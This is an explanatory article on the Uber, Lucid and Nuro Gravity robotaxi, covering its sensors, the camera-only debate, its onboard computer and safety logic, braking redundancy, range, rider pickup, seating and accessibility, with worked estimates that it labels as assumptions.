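Uber, Lucid and Nuro have not disclosed how many cameras, lidars and radars the robotaxi has, or their ranges. Sensor counts are available for the consumer Gravity, whose current driver-assistance system, DreamDrive 2, comes in a basic version called Premium and an optional Pro version. The table below compares both versions with Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. The Waymo and Tesla figures come from two secondary sources: Eastland's *特斯拉被困纯视觉* (2026), a Chinese article arguing that relying only on cameras has held Tesla back, and Rallies' *Waymo Deploys 29 Cameras, 5 Lidars for 'Superhuman'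 Safety*, a short market-news summary.

| Vehicle | Cameras | Lidars | Radars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Nuro |
| Consumer Gravity, DreamDrive 2 Premium (23 sensors in total) | 6 | None listed | Not broken out | Lucid |
| Consumer Gravity, DreamDrive 2 Pro (34 in total) | 14 | Forward-facing only | Not broken out | Lucid |
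| Waymo, fifth generation | 29 | 5 | 6 | Rallies |
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 | 4 | 6 | Eastland |
| Tesla robotaxi | 8 | 0 | 0 | Eastland |

Waymo says in a post that its sixth generation uses fewer than half as many cameras as the fifth. The new cameras have 17 megapixels each, so one camera can cover a wider view without losing detail.

The consumer car's totals include ultrasonic parking sensors and at least one camera that watches the driver. Washabaugh's *A Force to Be Reckoned With*, an Nvidia post that appears to date from late 2022, lists 14 cameras, one lidar, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors for an earlier DreamDrive Pro. That is 32 sensors, two fewer than Lucid now counts.

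Sensor totals are a poor guide to what a car can do. Waymo's sixth-generation taxi has 23 cameras, lidars and radars, and a basic consumer Gravity, whose driver has to keep both hands on the wheel, also has 23 sensors. The direction the sensors face and the detail they collect matter more. The consumer Gravity's only lidar faces forward because the car uses it mainly to help on the road ahead, and the driver is responsible for everything else. The robotaxi needs to measure distances on every side. Lucid doesn't say whether the robotaxi also keeps the consumer car's own cameras, radars and parking sensors, or whether Nuro's software uses them.

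The sensing range the car needs depends on its speed. At 45 mph, the maximum under Nuro's driverless testing permit, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes fairly firmly (at 4 metres per second squared) stops in about 70 metres. At 65 mph it needs about 135 metres. A lidar that gives a clear picture out to 150 metres would therefore leave ample margin on the suburban streets where the tests began, but little on a motorway.

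Nuro's programme hasn't named its lidar suppliers, although those of some other robotaxi programmes are public. Hesai (2025) announced that it supplies Motional's short-range lidar, and RoboSense announced that it supplies WeRide's. Awan describes the sensors in Nuro's programme as commercially available automotive parts, while Nuro's own page refers to "a proprietary sensor suite". Nuro probably designed the arrangement and bought most of the parts. The parts may also have changed since January, because Kothari reported unspecified hardware upgrades on the cars in November's driverless tests.

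### Are cameras enough?

Nuro, like Waymo and most of the industry, uses other sensors as well as cameras. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras. Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called lidar "a fool's errand". Nuro's co-founder Jiajun Zhu discussed the dispute in *The Sensor Debate* (Zhu, 2026), published on Nuro's site in March.

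People drive with their eyes, so light alone must carry enough information to drive at least as well as a person. According to Rallies, Tesla's head of AI says cameras already capture enough data and the remaining problem is AI rather than sensors. Contrary Research (2025) summarizes Musk's view that lidar and radar are too expensive, harder to scale up and unnecessary for safety. The case for using only cameras has become more plausible as AI has improved, because better software can extract more information from the same image.

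Dolgov accepts the point about human eyes and agrees that cameras are a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for matching an average driver, but disagrees that they are enough to go well beyond that. With weak sensors, Dolgov argued, the safety curve "flattens out way too early".

A calculation with invented numbers shows why it might. Suppose a camera-only car makes a dangerous software mistake in 1 of every 10,000 difficult encounters, and its cameras fail to capture the hazard in 1 of every million. At first the camera failures hardly matter. Once engineers have made the software a hundred times better, the two causes are equally common. Another hundredfold improvement would cut the total only by about half, because software can't fix the camera failures. Whether this limit matters in practice depends on how often cameras miss a hazard altogether. Dolgov showed cases, including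 a Phoenix dust storm in which lidar picked out a pedestrian whom the camera could barely see, but they don't show how often such failures happen. A camera-only car could also slow down or stop when its view is poor, giving up some service to stay safe.

Waymo has some more direct evidence. It found that visibility was far better with all three types of sensor than with one or more removed, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), which gives no numbers. The test is also not entirely fair to Tesla, because a model designed around three sensors may cope badly without one, while a model built for cameras from the start might have learned to compensate. A better test would develop both kinds with equal effort and compare them on the same roads. Axios concludes that Waymo's experience gives its argument weight but doesn't settle the matter.

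Waymo has a much better safety record on the road than Tesla. Electrek reports that over 220 million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo's cars had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had. It puts the crash rate of Tesla's robotaxis at about three times that of human drivers, even with a safety monitor in the front seat. The two figures cover different kinds of crash, and Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a supervisor by August, too few to measure rare serious crashes. The results are a good reason to trust Waymo's complete system more than Tesla's, but they can't show how much of the difference comes from lidar and radar. Waymo also has detailed maps, a separate check on the car's planned path and many more years of driverless driving.

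Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither camera-only nor multi-sensor cars reliably recognize unusual situations. If a camera misses 1 hazard in 1,000 and a lidar independently misses 1 in 1,000, both miss only 1 in a million. But if 1 hazard in 10,000 is so strange that the software misreads it whatever the sensors record, the car misses about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times more than multiplying the two rates suggests. Nuro's three types of sensor protect the Gravity well against darkness, glare and a muddy lens, but much less against a scene that its AI hasn't learned to interpret.

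Cost is probably Tesla's best argument, but it matters less for this car. Contrary Research estimated that the sensors cost $400 on a Tesla and $12,700 on a fifth-generation Waymo. Waymo says its costs have fallen with each generation since. Even at $12,700, a full set of sensors would add only about 16% to the consumer Gravity's starting price, so Uber's taxi would still be expensive without lidar and radar. The same set would add at least a quarter to the price of the cheaper Midsize.

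## Turning a driving decision into movement

Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 25 mph, or 11.2 metres per second, when a pedestrian steps onto a crossing 35 metres ahead. If the car needs one second to detect the pedestrian, plan a stop and start braking, it covers 11 metres in that time. To stop 3 metres short of the crossing, it has about 21 metres left and has to slow down at

speed² ÷ (2 × distance) = 11.2² ÷ (2 × 20.8) ≈ 3 metres per second squared.

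Passengers would notice this braking, but it is far from an emergency stop. If the car reacted in half a second, braking at 2.4 metres per second squared would be enough, so a quicker reaction also makes the ride gentler. The distances and times are invented.

### The onboard computer

Nvidia designed Thor, the chip in the robotaxi's computer, for self-driving cars and robots. In its specifications for a developer kit with one Thor chip, Nvidia (2025) lists up to 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, about four times as many as its previous car chip. Thor can reach 2,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, but the arithmetic is less precise because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit number. Engineers have to check that the rounding doesn't make the AI worse at recognizing, say, a pedestrian in a dark coat.

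These are peak speeds, and the chip also has to fetch the AI model from memory. The kit has 64 gigabytes of memory and can transfer 273 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion learned values, stored in 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so reading it once takes at least 13 thousandths of a second. At 25 mph, the car travels 14 cm in that time. It would travel 1.4 metres while the chip read a model ten times larger. Nuro hasn't published the size of its model.

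Nvidia says Thor supports uses up to ASIL D, the strictest level in ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics. This claim is about the chip's suitability and doesn't mean that the computer Nuro has built around it is certified. The developer kit includes a separate safety microcontroller, a type of small chip that can monitor a larger one.

It is unclear how many Thor chips the robotaxi has. The joint release from Lucid and its partners says only that the computer is "based on" Thor and that Thor is part of Nvidia's Hyperion platform. Nvidia describes Hyperion as a reference design with two Thor chips, but the performance it lists for the pair is roughly what its specifications give for one. Nvidia may have quoted the per-chip figure by mistake.

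The number of chips matters because a car with only one could lose its ability to drive if that chip failed. With two, Nuro could keep one ready to stop the car. In 2024 Nvidia said the Nuro Driver could run on "a single, centralized computing system", but also promised redundancy in safety-critical systems. These statements don't conflict, because a single computer can contain duplicate chips and power supplies.

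### An AI driver with fixed rules

Nvidia supplies the device drivers and other components below the operating system, and Nuro writes everything above them, Nuro's Tilo Schwarz said in *Interview by Dr. Juergen Dickmann, Senior Advisor DVN* (Dickmann, 2026). The joint release describes Nuro's part as an "end-to-end AI foundation model" combined with "clear, verifiable safety logic".

In an older self-driving system, one program detects objects, another predicts where they will go and a third plans the car's path. Engineers instead train an end-to-end model as a single system that turns sensor data into a driving plan. It can then learn behaviour that would be hard to write as rules. Schwarz gives the example of responding to a police officer waving traffic through, because nobody could write a rule for every possible gesture. But engineers may struggle to tell why the model produced a particular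 plan, or to show that it will always give way at a crossing.

Nuro therefore uses a hybrid. Its model also produces a readable list of objects, with their types and tracks, and the software can apply safety limits to them. In Hawkins (2026), *Why Nuro thinks being a robotaxi ‘second mover’ gives it an advantage*, Nuro's co-chief executive, Dave Ferguson, calls this "sanity checking". The software checks for plans that would bring the car too close to pedestrians or other vehicles, or break traffic rules.

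Nuro hasn't published the rules, but a simple one might require two metres of clearance from pedestrians. At a steady 25 mph, the car would reach the crossing in 3.1 seconds. By then, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second would be 4.4 metres from the kerb, which is about the middle of the car's lane on a street with a parking lane. The rule would therefore reject any plan to keep going at that speed, regardless of the model's confidence.

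But if the rules apply only to objects on the model's list, they can't protect a pedestrian the model has missed. A separate detector would cover some of those cases, for example one that brakes for any solid object the lidar finds in the car's path. Nuro hasn't said whether the robotaxi has such a detector. Rules can also be too strict. If the two-metre limit applied to everyone standing on the kerb, the car might never get through a busy junction.

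Waymo has chosen a similar mixture. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model trained end to end that also represents objects and roads explicitly, which allows safety checks while the car is driving. Waymo's good safety record makes the general approach credible, but Nuro has only just begun driverless road tests, so there is little evidence yet of how well it has implemented the approach.

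### From Nuro's request to Lucid's brakes

Once the software selects a plan, it sends Lucid's vehicle systems a request such as "slow down at 3 metres per second squared". Lucid says its partners don't have to manage brake pressure. Schwarz describes the interface as compact, covering steering, braking and acceleration, plus status and safety signals.

Asking for a deceleration is simpler for Nuro than asking for a braking force, because the force needed varies with the car's weight and the slope of the road. An empty consumer Gravity, at 2,678 kg, needs about 8,000 newtons for this stop, and one at its maximum permitted weight of 3,280 kg needs about 9,800. A 5% downhill slope adds another 1,300 newtons for the empty car. The brake pressure that produces a given force also varies with the temperature and wear of the brakes. Lucid knows its own brakes and can correct for all this, while Nuro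 can reuse most of its software on other vehicles.

Lucid's system slows the car by blending regenerative and hydraulic braking. In regenerative braking, the electric motors work as generators and return energy to the battery, while in hydraulic braking, fluid presses pads against discs and the energy is lost as heat.

At the start of the example stop, the brakes have to absorb about 90 kilowatts. The Grand Touring's motors can deliver up to 618 kilowatts when they drive the car, according to EVKX's *Lucid Gravity Grand Touring*, so they could probably do most of the braking. But a full or very cold battery can't accept much power, and regenerative braking fades as the car approaches a standstill. The hydraulic brakes then have to take over at the same rate, or the passengers will feel a lurch. The moving car carries only about 46 watt-hours of energy, and if the motors recover 70% of that,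 it can drive about another 200 metres.

Lucid's sensors also send Nuro's software data on how much braking force is available. Lucid says they measure pressure and position, which shows how hard the brakes can press but not how slippery the road is. Decelerating at 3 metres per second squared needs a friction coefficient of about 0.3, which wet asphalt normally provides and ice does not. If the road allowed only 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 31 metres to stop instead of 21 and would end up about 7 metres beyond the near edge of the crossing. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), a guide for Texas police and fire crews, rules out self-driving in snow or on ice.

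Errors can arise where Nuro's software meets Lucid's hardware, even if each company's part has passed its own tests. If the software expects full braking after 0.2 seconds but the brakes take 0.4, a car moving at 40 km/h travels about 2.2 metres further than planned. Lucid says engineers from both companies agree on their safety assumptions and control logic. Its tests include hardware-in-the-loop simulation, which connects real controllers to a simulated car and could expose such a delay before anyone drives the vehicle.

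While the car waits, a cabin screen tells the passengers that it has stopped for pedestrians, as GeekRadar describes.

### When a part fails

If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can usually still turn the wheel or press the brake pedal harder. The robotaxi can't rely on anyone to do that, so its steering and brakes must be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after one component fails. According to Nuro's Texas plan, its vehicles can keep operating safely after a single fault. After a significant fault, they switch on their hazard lights and stop safely.

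Lucid has duplicated the sensors that measure the steering angle and the torque, or twisting force, in the steering. By simple geometry, an error of one degree in the measured angle of the front wheels would put the car more than a metre off course after 20 metres. The driving software would normally detect and correct the drift, but on a narrow street the car might not have a metre to spare.

If two sensors disagree, the controller can detect a fault, but it can't identify the faulty sensor without comparing them with something else, such as a measurement of how fast the car is turning. Lucid mentions continuous self-monitoring but doesn't explain how the system chooses which sensor to trust. The torque sensors might also detect a passenger pulling on the steering wheel, though Lucid doesn't mention that use.

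To keep steering after a fault in its steering motor, a car needs a second motor or one motor with two independent sets of windings, not just duplicate sensors. Kothari reports that the Gravity has redundant steering systems, which suggests that Lucid has duplicated more than the sensors. Lucid's May post doesn't describe the motor.

Lucid advertises a "fail-operational braking pathway" that keeps stopping performance "stable and reliable" after a component fails. It doesn't say what the backup consists of or how strong it is. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared from 45 mph, the driverless limit, stops in about 25 metres. If the backup provided only half that deceleration, the car would need about 51 metres. Regenerative braking adds some protection because it works without brake fluid, but it needs the motors and the main battery.

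The steering, brakes and computer need electrical power. In addition to the large battery that drives the motors, the Gravity has two low-voltage batteries, one near each front suspension tower. If one goes flat or a crash damages it, the other can still supply power. The guide tells rescue crews to disconnect both, because the low-voltage system stays live until they do. That system powers the airbag controller, so one battery is evidently enough to keep at least the controller running.

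The guide doesn't specify whether either battery could also run Nuro's computer, the steering and the brakes, or for how long. The batteries' independence also matters because a short circuit could drain both unless the car can isolate the faulty side quickly.

Schwarz says Nuro tests for such problems by causing them deliberately. In simulation, engineers can cut off a sensor or disturb the timing of its signals thousands of times. On a closed track, they can create a real sensor or vehicle fault and watch how the car responds. The results would answer many of the open questions about the Gravity's backups, but Nuro hasn't published them.

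### Was the Gravity designed for autonomy?

Lucid says it designed the Gravity for autonomy from the earliest stages, with plans for redundant steering and braking. According to the company, most vehicles are designed for human drivers and adapted later.

The two batteries are probably the best evidence for this. Nuro took the description from Lucid's emergency guide for the 2025–2026 Gravity, which covers the consumer car, so the batteries don't appear to have been added for the robotaxi. Lucid also wrote the guide for firefighters, who have no interest in its robotaxi business. Still, backup power is useful in a consumer car too, because the exterior door handles and windows stop working without low-voltage power, according to the guide.

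Nuro also tests modified Toyota Priuses in Texas, always with a safety operator who takes control after a serious fault. Under Nuro's plan, only the Gravity may drive without one. This fits Lucid's claim that the Gravity is better prepared for driverless use, although Nuro may simply have no commercial reason to make the Prius driverless.

*Inside Lucid’s autonomy-ready architecture for next-gen robotaxi operations* (Awan, 2026) goes further than Lucid and describes the platform as "built for autonomy first, humans second". But the article's information came from Lucid's news feed, so it isn't independent confirmation. The description is also hard to believe because the car has a steering wheel and up to 828 horsepower.

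In its own post, Lucid claims more modestly that it engineered its control models "with future autonomous use cases in mind". That seems plausible, since Lucid could have expected to need duplicate systems for some kind of self-driving without planning a taxi. Its current work with Nuro on the controls also suggests that the original car needed more work than the slogan implies.

Independent tests could show whether the result is good enough. A laboratory could load the car to its maximum weight, disable one brake component and measure the stopping distance. It could repeat the stop with hot brakes, a full battery and a wet road, and measure the delay between the request and the braking each time. It could also disconnect a low-voltage battery in the middle of a turn. The brake tests matter more to riders than what Lucid intended when it began designing the Gravity, which only dated design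 documents from Lucid could show.

### Battery and range

With the equipment's constant power draw included, the robotaxi's range is

battery energy ÷ (driving energy per mile + equipment power ÷ average speed).

The consumer Grand Touring's battery holds 123 kilowatt-hours, of which EVKX lists 121 as usable. Dividing 121 by the official range of 450 miles gives 269 watt-hours per mile. If we assume that the equipment draws 1 kilowatt, as in the earlier estimate, but that the car averages only 12 mph including stops, the equipment adds 83 watt-hours per mile and cuts the range to about 344 miles.

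The closest published power figure is Nvidia's 350 watts for the developer kit with one Thor chip. That excludes the car's sensors and any separate cooling, and Nuro's computer may use more or less. The table below shows how much the answer depends on the load. For simplicity, it assumes driving uses 269 watt-hours per mile at both speeds.

| Constant load | What it could represent | Range at an average of 12 mph | Range at an average of 25 mph |
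|---|---|---|---|
| 350 W | One developer kit, at Nvidia's figure | 406 miles | 428 miles |
| 700 W | Two developer kits, without sensors | 370 miles | 408 miles |
| 1,000 W | Assumed total with sensors and cooling | 344 miles | 392 miles |
| 2,000 W | Assumed heavy load | 278 miles | 347 miles |

The starting figure is also uncertain because the robotaxi may not have the Grand Touring's battery. CarGurus' *2027 Lucid Gravity* lists 89 kilowatt-hours and 337 miles for the cheaper Touring version. The same 1-kilowatt load would cut that range to about 256 miles at 12 mph. Range also varies greatly with weather and type of road. EV Database's *Lucid Gravity Grand Touring (MY26-27)* estimates about 540 miles for the consumer car in a city in mild weather, but 280 on a motorway in the cold. With a 1-kilowatt load, the mild city estimate would fall to about 395 miles for the robotaxi.

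The companies have not published a figure for the halo's air drag. If the halo increases the car's total drag by 10% and the car's frontal area is 2.8 square metres, the car would use only about 2 more watt-hours per mile at 25 mph and 7 more at 45 mph. An extra 100 kg of equipment would add roughly 4 watt-hours per mile in rolling resistance, plus some energy lost each time the car stops and starts.

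The fleet's owner will also pay for energy lost during charging. Kelley Blue Book's *2027 Lucid Gravity Specs, Features & Options* gives the Grand Touring's official efficiency as 108 miles per gallon equivalent, or 312 watt-hours per mile. That is 16% more than the 269 in the calculation, mainly because the official figure includes these losses.

Even so, a shorter range may cause few problems in a city. At an average of 12 mph, 344 miles is almost 29 hours of driving, and the smaller Touring battery would last about 21 hours. Kothari reports that the consumer car can add 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes at a 400-kilowatt charger. With the 1-kilowatt load, the same energy would take the robotaxi about 153 miles, or nearly 13 hours at 12 mph. Uber may therefore be paying for a larger battery than a city taxi needs, unless it plans many long airport or motorway trips.

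## Finding the right car, getting in and seating a group

The robotaxi has no driver to call out a passenger's name, lift a suitcase into the boot or shut a door left open, so its lights, screens and motors do these jobs, or the rider does.

### From the kerb to the back seat

The rider sees the halo first. A band of light runs around it, partly to make the car more visible to other drivers and pedestrians, according to Hawkins. LED screens on its front and sides show messages such as "Hello" and the rider's initials. In January, Lucid and its partners also promised "clear status updates from pickup through dropoff", but didn't list them. The most useful update would probably be whether the car is ready for boarding or still looking for a place to stop.

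The screens reminded Hawkins of Beacon, a light Uber introduced in 2016 for cars with human drivers. It sat behind the windscreen and glowed in a colour the rider picked in the app. People can recognize a colour from farther away than they can read letters, but at night they can reliably tell only a handful of colours apart, so two riders outside the same theatre could easily have the same one. Waymo shows initials on its roof dome, and Gizmodo's *Uber’s Not Done With Self-Driving Cars Just Yet* likens the Gravity's initials to those.

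How far away riders can read the initials depends mainly on the height of the letters, which the companies haven't published. A person with normal (20/20) eyesight can just make out a letter that spans a twelfth of a degree, so they could read letters 8 cm tall from 55 metres. Someone with 20/40 vision would have to come within about 27 metres. Hawkins mentions no screen on the back of the halo, so a rider who walks up from behind may see only the side screen, at a sharp angle. Viewed at 20 degrees to the screen's surface, the letters look a third of their true width.

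Bright sun makes the letters harder to read. Direct sunlight delivers about 100,000 lux, and a dark screen that scatters 5% of it has a brightness of about 1,600 candelas per square metre before any LED lights up. If the LEDs add 5,000, the letters are about four times as bright as their background, but if they add only 1,000, the letters are 1.6 times as bright and look washed out. The companies haven't said how bright the screens are, and they exhibited the car indoors. Lucid has published an outdoor photograph of the "Hello" message, but the photographer could have chosen a favourable angle and time of day.

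The companies also haven't described how the doors unlock. *The Lucid Gravity Grand Touring Is a Minivan-Shaped Supercar* lists the "dumb key technology" that private owners use among the car's drawbacks, but taxi riders won't carry a key. Uber's app already unlocks the Waymo cars that people book through it, so the Gravity will probably work the same way. The outside handles need low-voltage power, however, so an electrical fault could lock a rider out even if the app is working.

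According to Carscoops, the companies expect riders to sit in the second row, where a screen greets them by name and shows where they are going. Lucid's photograph of the screen shows "Hey Anderson" and a button marked "START RIDE". Carscoops calls it "Start Drive", so the wording may have varied. Having to press the button gives riders time to stow their bags and fasten their seat belts.

The same screen has a button that opens the liftgate, the large rear door over the luggage space. If that is the only control, a rider with a suitcase has to get in, press the button, get out, load the case and get in again. At the destination, the rider has to remember to open the liftgate before getting out. A second button in the app or on the liftgate would solve both problems, but the companies haven't said whether there will be one.

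The liftgate may also affect the sensors. On most SUVs the rear spoiler is part of the liftgate, and Lucid has put sensors in the Gravity's spoiler. If they move with the liftgate, they point the wrong way while someone is loading bags, and the car has to confirm afterward that the liftgate has closed fully. A suitcase strap caught in the latch could leave the sensors slightly out of line.

### How often two cars would show the same initials

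Initials identify a car only if no other robotaxi nearby shows the same ones. If a share p of all riders have your initials and n other cars are waiting, the chance that at least one of them shows your initials is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose 20 other robotaxis are waiting outside a concert hall. There are 26 × 26 = 676 possible pairs of initials. If every pair were equally common, the chance that at least one of their riders shares yours would be about 3%. But far more people have the initials JS than XQ. If 2% of riders share your initials, the chance rises to about 33%.

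| Share of riders with your initials | 3 other cars | 20 other cars | 50 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 676 (all pairs equally common) | 0.4% | 3% | 7% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 6% | 33% | 64% |

The shares in the table are assumptions, since Uber hasn't published how common its riders' initials are. The formula also treats the riders as unrelated, so it would underestimate the risk after a wedding where many guests share a surname. At first, 20 of these cars will rarely be waiting in the same place, because the test fleet has only a little over a hundred.

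Uber has to worry about a mix-up between any two riders, which is more likely than a mix-up involving one particular rider. Among 21 cars there are 210 possible pairs. Even if all initials were equally common, the chance that at least two cars had the same initials would be about 27%.

Colour could help riders with the same initials tell their cars apart. Gizmodo describes the halo's lights as coloured, though the companies haven't said whether the colour differs from rider to rider. If Uber gave each rider one of six colours at random, the chance of a match would fall from 33% for initials alone to about 6% for initials and colour together.

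For ordinary rides, Uber's app provides a second check by showing the car's unique number plate, but people in a hurry may not compare it. Unlocking the car through the app would be a stronger check because the wrong car would stay locked, unless its own rider had just opened it. A rider who got into the wrong car could still notice the mistake from the name and destination on the rear screen.

Together these checks could make a wrong ride rare, even where matching initials are common. In the 33% case, if half of the affected riders walk to the wrong car first, 10% of those find it unlocked, and 5% of those who get in overlook the name on the screen and press the button, about 1 rider in 1,200 would leave in the wrong car. All these rates are invented, but they show why the lock and the rear screen matter at least as much as the halo. The greeting also reduces privacy, since a stranger who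 opens the wrong door may learn another rider's name and destination.

Initials can also confuse riders who didn't book the car. If a woman orders a car for her father, he needs to know whether to look for her initials or his. The companies haven't explained what the halo will show in that case.

### Which version carries six

Nuro advertises "configurations that comfortably fit up to six passengers" and leave generous room for luggage. The plural "configurations" suggests more than one seating layout. TechCrunch reported that the car in Las Vegas had two rows of seats and that Uber said a three-row version would follow, so the show car almost certainly couldn't carry six riders.

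According to Glucker's review, the consumer Gravity has up to seven seats. The companies probably got their figure of six by subtracting the driver's seat, although they don't explain it in their announcements. InsideEVs describes the robotaxi's interior as mostly unchanged, which also suggests that it keeps the consumer car's seats. Passenger capacity would be the same during supervised tests, when a safety operator sits in the driver's seat.

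The table compares three possible layouts, assuming that each has two front seats and that nobody rides in the driver's seat. The companies haven't confirmed any of these layouts for the robotaxi.

| Assumed layout, front to back | Total seats | Riders if the front passenger seat is open | Riders if the front row is closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 + 3 + 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

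On these assumptions, the two-row car carries at most four people. Only the seven-seat layout can carry six, and one of them has to sit in front, within reach of the steering wheel. Uber could keep riders out of the front so they can't interfere with the controls, but it would then have to lower the advertised capacity to five. New Mobility's *CES 2026* (2026) calls the vehicle a "six-seat version", which, taken literally, would leave room for only five riders.

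A family of five needs to know which version Uber is sending before the car arrives. Uber could list the two versions separately in its app, as it already does with ordinary and larger cars, but the partners have not announced how they will divide the fleet between the two versions.

Luggage space shrinks when the third row is in use because the seats take up room that bags could fill. For example, a luggage floor 110 cm wide and 50 cm deep behind an upright third row would hold three large suitcases side by side, each 70 cm tall, 45 cm wide and 28 cm thick. Folding the third row might increase the depth to 110 cm, enough for two rows of three. Four riders could then bring a large case each, while six riders would have space for only three cases unless they stacked some or held them on their laps.

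The companies have not published luggage volumes for either version of the robotaxi. The consumer Gravity has a storage compartment under the bonnet, but they haven't said whether robotaxi riders may use it. Carrying two fewer riders, each with a suitcase, in the two-row version would free about 190 kg of the car's weight allowance for the self-driving equipment. The two-row car may therefore be easier to put into service, as well as better for an airport trip.

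### Doors, the third row and child seats

Glucker calls the Gravity "a set of sliding doors away from being a minivan". Its hinged doors are a disadvantage for a taxi because they swing out into the space that cyclists use, and a rider can leave one open. Waymo's newer Ojai van has powered sliding doors, which take up less room and can close themselves.

A car with an open door can't safely drive away. If riders leave a door ajar after 1 trip in 500, a fleet of 100 cars that each give 20 rides a day would have four stranded cars a day. If help takes half an hour to arrive, the fleet loses only two hours of service a day, but each car may block a bus stop or a traffic lane while it waits. A motor could pull a nearly closed door shut, but a wide-open door needs a person or a much stronger mechanism, which must also avoid trapping fingers.

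In their January release, the companies did not mention doors left open, and they haven't said whether the car warns riders getting out about an approaching cyclist. The sensors could detect the cyclist, but the car would need a way to sound an alert or briefly keep the door shut. The Uber employees' test rides should have shown how often people leave doors open, though at first the safety operator could step out to close them.

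Getting into the third row usually means sliding or folding a second-row seat forward and climbing past it. A private owner learns which lever to pull, but a taxi passenger new to the car has to find it, perhaps at night while others wait outside. The companies have not announced instructions, powered seats or any other help. If they have kept the consumer car's mechanism, the two people in the back will also need those in the second row to let them out.

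Child seats make seating a group harder. California generally requires children under eight to ride in a child or booster seat, and a seat strapped into the second row can block the way to the third. Parents need a few minutes to fit one properly, so the car has to wait without the delay counting as a missed pickup. The partners have not announced whether Uber will supply child seats, how long the car will wait or whether anyone will check that a seat is secure. Families who bring their own seats also have to carry them after the ride.

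### Blind riders and wheelchair users

Someone with 20/200 vision, the US threshold for legal blindness, would have to stand within about 5.5 metres to read an 8 cm letter on the halo. A rider with no sight cannot use the initials at all. A sound the rider can trigger from a phone and spoken directions to the door handle would help. Inside, a blind rider needs a voice interface, physical buttons or an accessible app to start the trip, because they cannot find "START RIDE" by touch on a flat screen. The companies did not address blind riders in the January release or on Nuro's programme page.

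They did not mention wheelchairs there either. A person who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat might manage the Gravity, but somebody then has to fold the wheelchair and lift it into the back. A human driver would often do this, but a robotaxi has no driver, so a rider travelling alone could end up in the seat with the wheelchair still on the pavement.

People who must stay in their wheelchairs during the ride would need a different vehicle or a major conversion. If the cabin floor is 45 cm above the road, the Gravity's total height of 1.66 metres leaves at most 1.21 metres inside, before subtracting the thickness of the roof. An adult in a wheelchair commonly sits about 1.3 metres tall. Companies that convert minivans solve this by lowering the floor, but the Gravity's battery is in the way. A ramp that rises 1 metre for every 6 metres of length would also have to be 2.7 metres long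 to reach that floor.

Lucid's list of cabin changes does not include a ramp, wheelchair anchorage or lowered floor. Uber could send wheelchair users an accessible van with a human driver, as it does in some cities today, but they would depend on how many vans are available and how long they take to arrive.

Regulatory filings may eventually resolve some of these questions. The California Public Utilities Commission reviews passenger safety plans from companies in its driverless deployment programme. On 28 January 2026, Waymo asked it to approve an updated plan covering a larger service area and the Ojai. The commission suspended that request until as late as 27 June for further staff review. A similar plan for the Gravity could show how Uber and Nuro intend to help people who can't read the halo or climb into the car unaided.

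## Following and controlling the ride from the cabin screens

Riders in the robotaxi have no driver to ask why the car has stopped halfway through a turn, so they have to rely on its three screens. The second row has a touchscreen, the middle of the front has another, and a 34-inch curved display sits behind the steering wheel.

### Which seats each screen serves

| Screen | Who can use it | Content described so far | Source |
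|---|---|---|---|
| Rear touchscreen | Second-row riders | Greeting, start button, drop-off time, animations of the drive, comfort controls | Lucid, Carscoops |
| Central front touchscreen | A rider in the front passenger seat | No separate description | TechCrunch |
| 34-inch display | Anyone with a clear view forward | Uber's interface and the driving view | Lucid |

The 34-inch display shows Uber's interface next to the driving view, which Lucid calls an "autonomy viewer". This view shows what the car detects and what it plans to do. Riders in the back need larger text because they sit farther from the display. From 2 metres away, someone with 20/20 vision can just make out letters 3 mm tall, but needs letters about 9 mm tall to read comfortably. From a third-row seat 3 metres away, comfortable text would be about 13 mm tall, and the headrests in front may hide it.

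The rear touchscreen is the easiest to reach from the second row, where the companies expect most people to sit. If Uber keeps riders out of the front, they will have little use for the central touchscreen. Third-row riders probably can't reach either screen and would have to ask someone else to turn down the music, unless Uber's app has the same controls. The companies haven't said whether it does.

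A safety operator or depot worker driving the car needs a speedometer and warning lights, so the 34-inch display presumably also has a mode for manual driving, though Lucid hasn't described one.

### From the greeting to the drop-off

After the rider reads the greeting and presses the start button, the rear screen shows the estimated drop-off time and animations of what the car is doing, according to Carscoops. The animations cover the next few seconds of driving. Riders can also open an ordinary Uber-style map to check the route and remaining time.

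Uber may have to calculate arrival times differently for the robotaxi because Nuro's driverless testing permit limits it to 45 mph. At that speed, a 10-mile trip takes at least 13 minutes, and longer if the car has to stop at lights, compared with about 9 minutes for a person driving on the motorway at 65 mph. The limit may change before the public launch, and Uber hasn't said how it will estimate the times.

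During the ride, passengers can use the cabin screens to adjust the heated seats, climate control and music. The screens also have buttons for contacting support and asking the car to pull over. It isn't clear whether each seat has its own temperature setting, or whether Uber will cap the music volume so that riders can hear any announcements.

Comfort settings also affect range. With hypothetical loads of 75 watts each, two heated seats would reduce the earlier estimate of 344 miles at 12 mph to about 332. A cabin heater with a hypothetical 3-kilowatt load on a cold day would reduce the original 344 miles to about 200. A fleet owner may therefore prefer to warm the seats rather than the whole cabin.

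Visitors to CES couldn't try the software, so they couldn't see how quickly the screen responds to touch or what it displays after losing its data connection. TechCrunch found that the interface on display looked much like Waymo's. This may help, because people who have ridden in a Waymo will already know roughly what to do. The design might change before the car reaches the streets, according to Engadget's *Uber reveals the design of its robotaxi at CES 2026* (2026).

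### What the driving view draws

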